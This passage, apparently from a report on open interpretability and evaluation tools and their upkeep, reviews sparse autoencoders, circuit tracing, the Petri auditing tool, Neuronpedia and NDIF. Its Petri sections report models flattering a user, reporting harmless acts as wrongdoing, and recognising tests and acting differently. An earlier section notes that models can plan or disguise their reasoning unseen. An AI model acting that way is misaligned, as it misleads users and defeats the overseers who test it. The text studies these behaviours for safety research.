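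The SAEs did help the researchers prepare the data. One of the features that best separated the two original datasets seemed to represent question marks, and the researchers then found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and similar faults before comparing the SAEs with the linear probe. The corrections helped the probe too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the SAEs.

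Smith and colleagues wrote that these results were "not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on AxBench, on Kantamneni and colleagues, and on a study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, in which SAEs were worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. Outside researchers had thus helped to change Google DeepMind's research priorities by testing its free tool, Gemma Scope. If the lab had kept Gemma Scope to itself, its team would have had less evidence, and many outsiders would probably have kept expecting too much from SAEs.

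The outside studies were less independent than they appear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote the 113-dataset study, and Arthur Conmy, another member of the Google DeepMind team, co-wrote the one on forgetting. Only AxBench came from a group without a member of that team, though Wu and colleagues thanked Nanda for advice on selecting features. The team's involvement makes the conclusion more credible in one way, because people who had helped build the SAEs had reason to hope for a better result.

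### What defenders of SAEs replied

Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who mentored the subliminal learning fellows, thought the team had tested the wrong claim. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. He also didn't count an ordinary probe as interpretability unless someone examines the direction it finds. He therefore saw a probe outperforming an SAE as evidence against the usefulness of interpretability in general more than against SAEs in particular.

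A member of the team answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against SAEs if a probe can do it and SAEs can't. The size of the gap also suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. But Smith and colleagues conceded part of Marks's point, saying that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win this kind of test.

Marks thought interpretability was most valuable for removing one influence on a model when nobody has data that isolates it. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A researcher can find the SAE features about gender and switch them off, without first collecting biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that this made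 the example less impressive, but he still expected the approach to matter where deleting a list of words wouldn't work. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, because anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could spend it on collecting data instead.

In a later reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blamed much of the poor steering in AxBench on Neuronpedia's automatic labels. They labelled Gemma Scope features with the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. Steering with the 50 best matches from a site often worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting still did better.

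The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that fitted their labels best, whereas LoRA's score comes from a random sample of concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Even so, the SAEs scored almost as high as prompting on whether an answer contained the concept. This is good evidence that some SAE features have the effects their labels describe, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to control a model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of "controlled damage" that is more useful in research than in products.

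Two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark did the study with money from Danish foundations, and they needed nothing from Google beyond the files it had already published. Most of the experiments took less than a day on a single machine.

### The August 2025 review

Circuit tracing received a more organised examination in August 2025, when researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published the joint review mentioned above. EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own software for attribution graphs, so the comparison did not depend on Anthropic's code.

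Lindsey and colleagues reported that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing and nobody could interpret others. The graphs for Gemma 2 2B again showed both the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and the shortcut that bypasses Texas. New results from tracing included features in Llama 3.2 1B that mark the end of a clause. The model uses them to interpret an ambiguous opening such as "Because the suspect changed the file", and changing them changes how it continues the sentence.

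Earlier research had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs of the same task showed, rather than a helix, features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of numbers. Both descriptions can predict the model's answers, but they are different explanations of how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from the tool, because the way transcoders are trained preserves information but not its geometry.

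Goodfire found something similar in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. The graph contained very narrow features, including one that suppresses numbers below 11 only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, whereas an earlier study had described a more general mechanism. The graph also contained a feature that favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Goodfire's researchers thought the narrow features were probably a product of how transcoders learn.

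Four of the teams also split the work of testing eleven kinds of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders did best, even against per-layer ones with about as many parameters, but the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. Some changes that made a transcoder more accurate did not improve the graphs. In one test, further training brought the altered model's predictions closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

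Researchers usually store a model's activations so that they can shuffle them before training a transcoder. For Llama 3.2 1B, the activations for a billion tokens take up over 130 terabytes. The teams found that training without any shuffling hardly affected the final transcoder, so a small university group can compute activations during training and avoid most of the storage.

### Planning ahead

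*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, uses the circuit-tracing library to study whether models plan words in advance. It tests Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model must already represent "accountant".

The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model was right in more than 80 percent of the cases that required "an". Its graphs contained features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such features, the models became worse at choosing "an". When they made the features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, the model did much better.

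The Qwen3 models, however, mostly did not plan rhyming couplets the way Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Anthropic had found that Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", chose "rabbit" in advance and wrote the second line to lead up to it. The Qwen3 models mostly wrote most of the second line without a plan, then used the sound at the end of the first line to find a rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen confirmed this by replacing the features for one rhyme with those for another. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the words before it fit no better than the original ones had. Planning matters for safety because a model that plans far ahead without writing its plan down could hide its intentions from anyone who reads its output.

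Hanna did this work as an Anthropic fellow, with an OpenAI Superalignment grant and a doctoral fellowship from Google, and Ameisen works at Anthropic. The work is clearer evidence of what the Superalignment money produced than the governance paper that acknowledged the same programme. But when several labs support the same line of research, it can be hard to say which lab's support kept it going.

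### Whether transcoders are needed

One of the library's developers has since questioned how much transcoders add. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared each feature in 13 open transcoders, including those in Gemma Scope 2, with the individual neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. Researchers had turned to transcoders largely because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

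Many features were close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, the share of such features in the dictionary rose from 6 percent in the 1B model to 37 percent in the 27B model. They were active so often that they accounted for 58 percent of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83 percent in the largest. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from a different random start, these features reappeared, while the rest varied much more.

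They also replaced the MLPs with only their most active neurons, plus a small learned correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than replacing the MLPs with transcoders did. Transcoders were still much better at representing rare and specific things. For particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in about 76 percent of cases, and the best neuron almost never did.

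*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had already repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using neurons alone, with similar results. If this approach holds up, outsiders will depend less on labs for tools, because anyone who has a model's weights has its neurons, while transcoders for a large model are expensive to train. Google's and Anthropic's releases would still have been useful, because outsiders needed open transcoders to make this comparison.

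### Whether free tools choose the questions

Free tools influence which models people study. Wu and colleagues wrote that they preferred models that already had trained SAEs, to save money. They stopped at Gemma 2 9B because nobody had published labels for the 27B model's features. Hanna and Ameisen stayed within one model family partly because comparable models from other families had no open transcoders.

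Researchers even tend to study the same layer. AxBench, the 113-dataset study, Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test and *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* all use layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Two of the teams had a good reason, since their probes worked best there. But researchers who keep returning to one layer of a model from 2024 could easily mistake its peculiarities for general facts.

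Results are also much easier to compare when researchers use the same model and tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski reused the 113 datasets to compare neurons with transcoders, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* likewise includes a test with 113 probing tasks.

It is harder to show that the tools influence which questions people ask, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done without them. One worrying sign is that much of the work is about the tools themselves. AxBench, the 113-dataset study, Jørgensen and Hansen's reply and Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison all evaluate SAEs or transcoders, while Ferrando and colleagues, and Hanna and Ameisen, used them to learn about a model. Somebody had to check the tools, but years of checking take time that the same people could have spent studying models' behaviour. But using the tools plainly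 did not commit researchers to a favourable conclusion about them.

### From small models to frontier models

The largest model with a full set of Gemma Scope tools has 27 billion parameters, and most of the studies used models with 14 billion or fewer. Whether their findings apply to the most capable closed models depends on the kind of finding.

Some simple mechanisms found in small models also appear in larger ones. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, both Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku work out that the state is Texas before answering Austin. In November 2024, an outside team, Ferrando and colleagues, found features for known and unknown names in Gemma, a small open model. Four months later, Anthropic described a related mechanism in Haiku, its closed model, where features for familiar people suppress the features that lead it to decline a question. Still, Haiku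 is far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026.

Researchers can also look for trends across the model sizes available to them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatic labels for SAE features still fit when a text's language, script or wording changes. Its main analysis uses Gemma 3 27B, and the pattern also held in the 1B and 12B models and in Llama 3.1 8B. A result that holds from 1 to 27 billion parameters is more likely to hold beyond that range than one from a single model.

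Other results change with model size. Steering with the unknown-name feature had a weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B model, and planning was stronger in larger Qwen3 models. The share of neuron-like features also rose with size in Gemma 3, but Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stayed the same width. With wider transcoders, the share might not rise.

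Small models are least informative about behaviour they don't have. Someone who had studied only Qwen3 could have concluded that language models hardly plan their rhymes, but Haiku does plan them. Hanna and Ameisen could not study how a model disguises its real reasoning, which Anthropic had traced in Haiku, because the Qwen3 models they used struggled with such complex tasks. They expect circuit tracing to work on this kind of behaviour as open models improve, but few open transcoders exist for large models.

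## Moving tools to independent custodians and public infrastructure

A lab cannot recall a tool once outsiders have legal copies, but the tool can still become useless if nobody maintains it. Somebody has to host it, fix it, adapt it to new models and pay for that work, under a licence that allows all this. A trained sparse autoencoder needs few repairs, but it works on only one model, and researchers eventually move on to newer ones. Software that tests models through an API can test newer models too, but those models may recognise the tests, and companies keep changing what their APIs allow.

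### How Petri tests a model

Participants in MATS and the Anthropic fellowship developed Petri, a tool for automatically testing how models behave, and Anthropic released it in October 2025. A researcher starts with a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation in ordinary language. One model, the auditor, acts out the situation with the model under test, the target. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, the user's messages and the results of any tools the target calls, so no real code runs. A third model, the judge, reads the finished conversation and scores it.

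Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* works through a seed in which the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode. In the opening message, the user has been awake for two days and wants help emptying their savings that night and driving to Nevada. If the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a softer version, such as asking for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps a record of the first attempt, so it can compare the two replies.

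According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a conversation has at most 30 turns by default, and the judge can score it from 1 to 10 on 38 built-in scales. In the manic episode example, the target gets 6 for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user too readily) and 1 for awareness of being tested. The judge also scores the audit itself, because a target's reply means little if the auditor got stuck in a loop or invented an implausible situation.

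Rollback helps researchers find bad behaviour but not estimate how common it is, since the auditor can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Average scores are also a poor measure of how common a behaviour is, because they depend on how many of the seeds invite it, a number Anthropic describes as largely arbitrary. Comparing two models on the same seeds is more informative than looking at either model's score alone.

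For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

The individual conversations were more interesting than the ranking. When Anthropic had models work for fictional companies, some tried to report harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been following a familiar kind of story rather than weighing the harm. Anyone can check this finding by reading what the models wrote, without relying on the judge's scores.

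### Keeping the tests current

Many capable models now recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so an old set of seeds may make a new model look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. A classifier checks what the auditor is about to send and triggers a rewrite if it looks unrealistic. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the old seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and making the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. The two changes together cut the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47 percent. Anthropic had no firm evidence about models that recognised a test without saying so.

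After the rewriting, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because some of them missed the better-hidden opportunities. A falling score on an updated test can therefore result from models missing such opportunities.

Anthropic also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and reduced its reliance on its own models. It ran every seed once with a Claude auditor and once with an OpenAI auditor, then had judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score each conversation. This produced 1,086 sets of scores for each target.

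Companies can unintentionally disable part of a test by changing what their models allow. Petri's auditor can write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target continue, a technique called prefilling. Meridian Labs now leaves prefilling off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it. Someone has to notice each such change and adjust the software.

### The transfer to Meridian Labs

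Mitchell (2026) reported on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic had passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes software for evaluating AI. Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any lab so that others would regard its results as neutral and credible. The company compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. The reasoning is sound, because competitors have reason to distrust an Anthropic tool that ranks an Anthropic model first, even if the ranking is correct.

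Petri already had users outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it has a practical reason to want the tool well maintained.

Meridian was a natural choice for Petri, which runs on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source evaluation software. JJ Allaire was leading Inspect's development on the institute's staff when he described it in *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024). By June 2026 he was a founder at Meridian, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, which also reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect. Many changes to Inspect could break Petri, and Meridian can now fix both.

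Meridian controls the official version of Petri and publishes it from its own account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It describes the project as a collaboration with the UK institute's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Meridian does not list who can approve changes. PyPI, the main directory of Python software, lists Inspect and two of Petri's companion tools under Allaire's personal account, though other people may share control. Losing one person could therefore disrupt the work, at least temporarily.

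It could not end the project, because Petri's licence, which the software directory SourceForge lists as MIT, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. Meridian still offers version 2 for researchers whose programs don't work with version 3.

Anthropic did not name a funder for Meridian in its announcement, or say whether it would continue to supply staff or money. If Anthropic pays most of Meridian's bills, Petri still depends on Anthropic financially, even though its management is independent. Meridian could settle this by publishing who its donors are and how much each gave.

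Upkeep of this kind can be hard to fund. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a companion library of more than 200 ready-made tests, have sought funding on Manifund, a site where donors support small projects. The library's users include METR and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Meridian based two features on code by an outside programmer who was working on month-long grants. In a report to donors on Manifund, the programmer asked for another $10,000 for the following month.

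Petri's users still depend on the labs. A full run takes a few hours and substantial API credit, and the examples in Meridian's guide use Claude models as both auditor and judge. Users can choose other models, but most of the capable ones belong to companies whose models are being tested. Meridian warns that a company may block an account that generates too many harmful requests, so an outside researcher could be unable to test that company's models even with the latest version of Petri.

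An addition called Dish makes the tests more realistic but ties them more closely to the labs' products. In an ordinary audit, the auditor invents the target's working environment. Dish, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, instead puts the target inside the real software of a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with that agent's real system prompt and tools. The auditor intercepts most of the target's attempts to use those tools and makes up the results. Using the real software removes many signs of a test, but the maintainers will have to keep up with changes to three companies' products.

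### Neuronpedia and Decode Research

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023 with data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment project. The team that supplied them no longer exists, but the website still runs. It now hosts more than five terabytes of data on open models, including the texts that activate each feature and automatic labels, and offers tools for steering. In October 2026 users could search more than 50 million features and other directions. Its parent organisation, Decode Research, also supports SAELens, a widely used library for training and running SAEs.

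Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and other donors, but gives no amounts. Decode has also raised money for particular costs. It applied on Manifund for computing money to generate pages about features. Neel Nanda, of the team behind Gemma Scope, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Decode's donation page also lists David Chanin, who trained the Gemma 4 SAEs that Neuronpedia hosts, as a donor. This seems to be a small community in which the same people build, use and help pay for the tools.

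If Decode closed, other people could legally revive Neuronpedia. Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that anyone could run their own copy of the site, and released over four terabytes of data covering 11 models, which fits on a single hard drive. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, the code is in Lin's personal GitHub account, but other GitHub users had made 98 copies by April 2026.

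The replacement would take a while to become as useful as the original. Links in papers to particular features and attribution graphs would stop working unless the new owner also took over the web address. Somebody would also have to pay for the chips that run models when visitors steer them or generate graphs. Any data that Decode had not exported would be lost. Gemma Scope would still be available because Google distributes the SAEs separately, but researchers would lose the easiest way to browse them.

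The greatest loss would probably be the staff. Lin thought the biggest risk of the 2025 release was that outsiders would find the code too poorly documented or organised to use. He also expected his team to keep doing most of the work of adding other researchers' projects in the near term. Reliance on the staff may have become less of a problem, because Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that, with a good prompt, AI could often build an interpretability tool for a few dollars. They were already having trouble keeping track of new tools, so they started a public directory. But cheaper programming doesn't reduce the cost of running large models for thousands of visitors.

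Although Neuronpedia is independent, seven of the nine releases it featured in October 2026 came from Anthropic, Anthropic's fellows or Google DeepMind.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Public money can help cover the high cost of running large models. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service for studying open-weight models (Northeastern University, 2024). Northeastern runs it with the Delta supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

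The service works with NNsight, the library that can also connect to circuit-tracer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a very large model works out the capital of Texas the same way Gemma 2 2B does. On her laptop, she writes a short program that gives the model the Dallas prompt, replaces its activations at one layer with those from a prompt about Oakland, and records the probability of "Sacramento".

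*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains that NNsight collects the requested steps into an "intervention graph" instead of running the program line by line. The graph lists the operations and where in the model to perform them. NNsight sends it to NDIF, where the server carries out the steps while the model processes the prompt, then returns the values the researcher asked for. Because the model is already loaded, many researchers can share it.

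Sharing matters because large models need a lot of hardware. The largest language model that NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the largest model that Gemma Scope covers. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, so a university would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips just to hold them.

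NDIF lets researchers read and change activations but, unlike Gemma Scope, does not provide a dictionary for interpreting them. A researcher can train a linear probe on Llama 405B or test the effect of an intervention, but nobody has put SAEs for that model on Neuronpedia. Meta released the model in July 2024, so it is also well behind the best open models of late 2026. NDIF can deploy other models on request, but each needs chips that somebody has to pay for after the grant runs out.

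A lab could use similar software to give outsiders the kind of access to a closed model that Casper and colleagues describe. The lab would have to limit how many activations each user could download and check what users' programs did. But much of the software already exists, and the main obstacle is getting the labs' permission.

### Who trains the next suite

Universities, nonprofits, startups and individuals have all trained SAEs. Neuronpedia's October 2026 list shows who trained them for some of the best-known open models.

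| Models | Who trained SAEs for them | Relation to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and 3 | Google DeepMind | Its maker |
| Gemma 4 | David Chanin | Outside researcher |
| Qwen | Alibaba, Adam Karvonen, David Chanin | Its maker and outside researchers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenMOSS at Fudan University, EleutherAI | University team and nonprofit |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | Startup |
| gpt-oss 20B | Andy Arditi | Outside researcher |
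| Olmo 3 | David Chanin, Bartosz Cywinski | Outside researchers |

Most of these collections are much less complete than Google's. Goodfire has worked on larger models than Google has opened to this kind of study. It has one SAE for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and two for DeepSeek's R1, a far larger reasoning model (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Researchers cannot use these three SAEs to trace how a concept develops from layer to layer, as they can with Gemma Scope 2, which has SAEs for every layer of five models.

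Some outside suppliers have lab funding too. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the company's investors. A startup can also stop giving SAEs away if it finds a more profitable use for them.

Gemma 4 still had no official suite in August 2026, when Google's *Analyze Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2* offered suites only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Outsiders have trained SAEs for Gemma 4, but these are far less complete than the official suites.

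Google may still release its own suite of SAEs for Gemma 4. It published SAEs for Gemma 2 about a month after releasing the model and for Gemma 3 after nine months, so a Gemma 4 suite would not yet be unusually late. But Google DeepMind's team had already made SAE research a lower priority by the time it released Gemma Scope 2, the suite for Gemma 3, so a doctoral student planning a thesis would be unwise to count on a third release.

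The supply of models looks better than the supply of suites. In 2026 Google released Gemma 4 in several sizes, the largest of which has 31 billion parameters and can fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI has openly released gpt-oss 20B and a small model for Python code that it designed to be easier to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models on Neuronpedia range from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, so researchers can check whether a finding changes with model size. DeepSeek has continued to release weights. Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model.

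Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, best suits researchers who want to depend as little as possible on the big companies. The institute publishes its training data as well as the weights, so outsiders can train SAEs on the same text the model learned from, which is impossible with Gemma. But Olmo does not have trained SAEs for every layer, so a group that moved there from Gemma 3 would give up trained tools totaling more than a trillion parameters.
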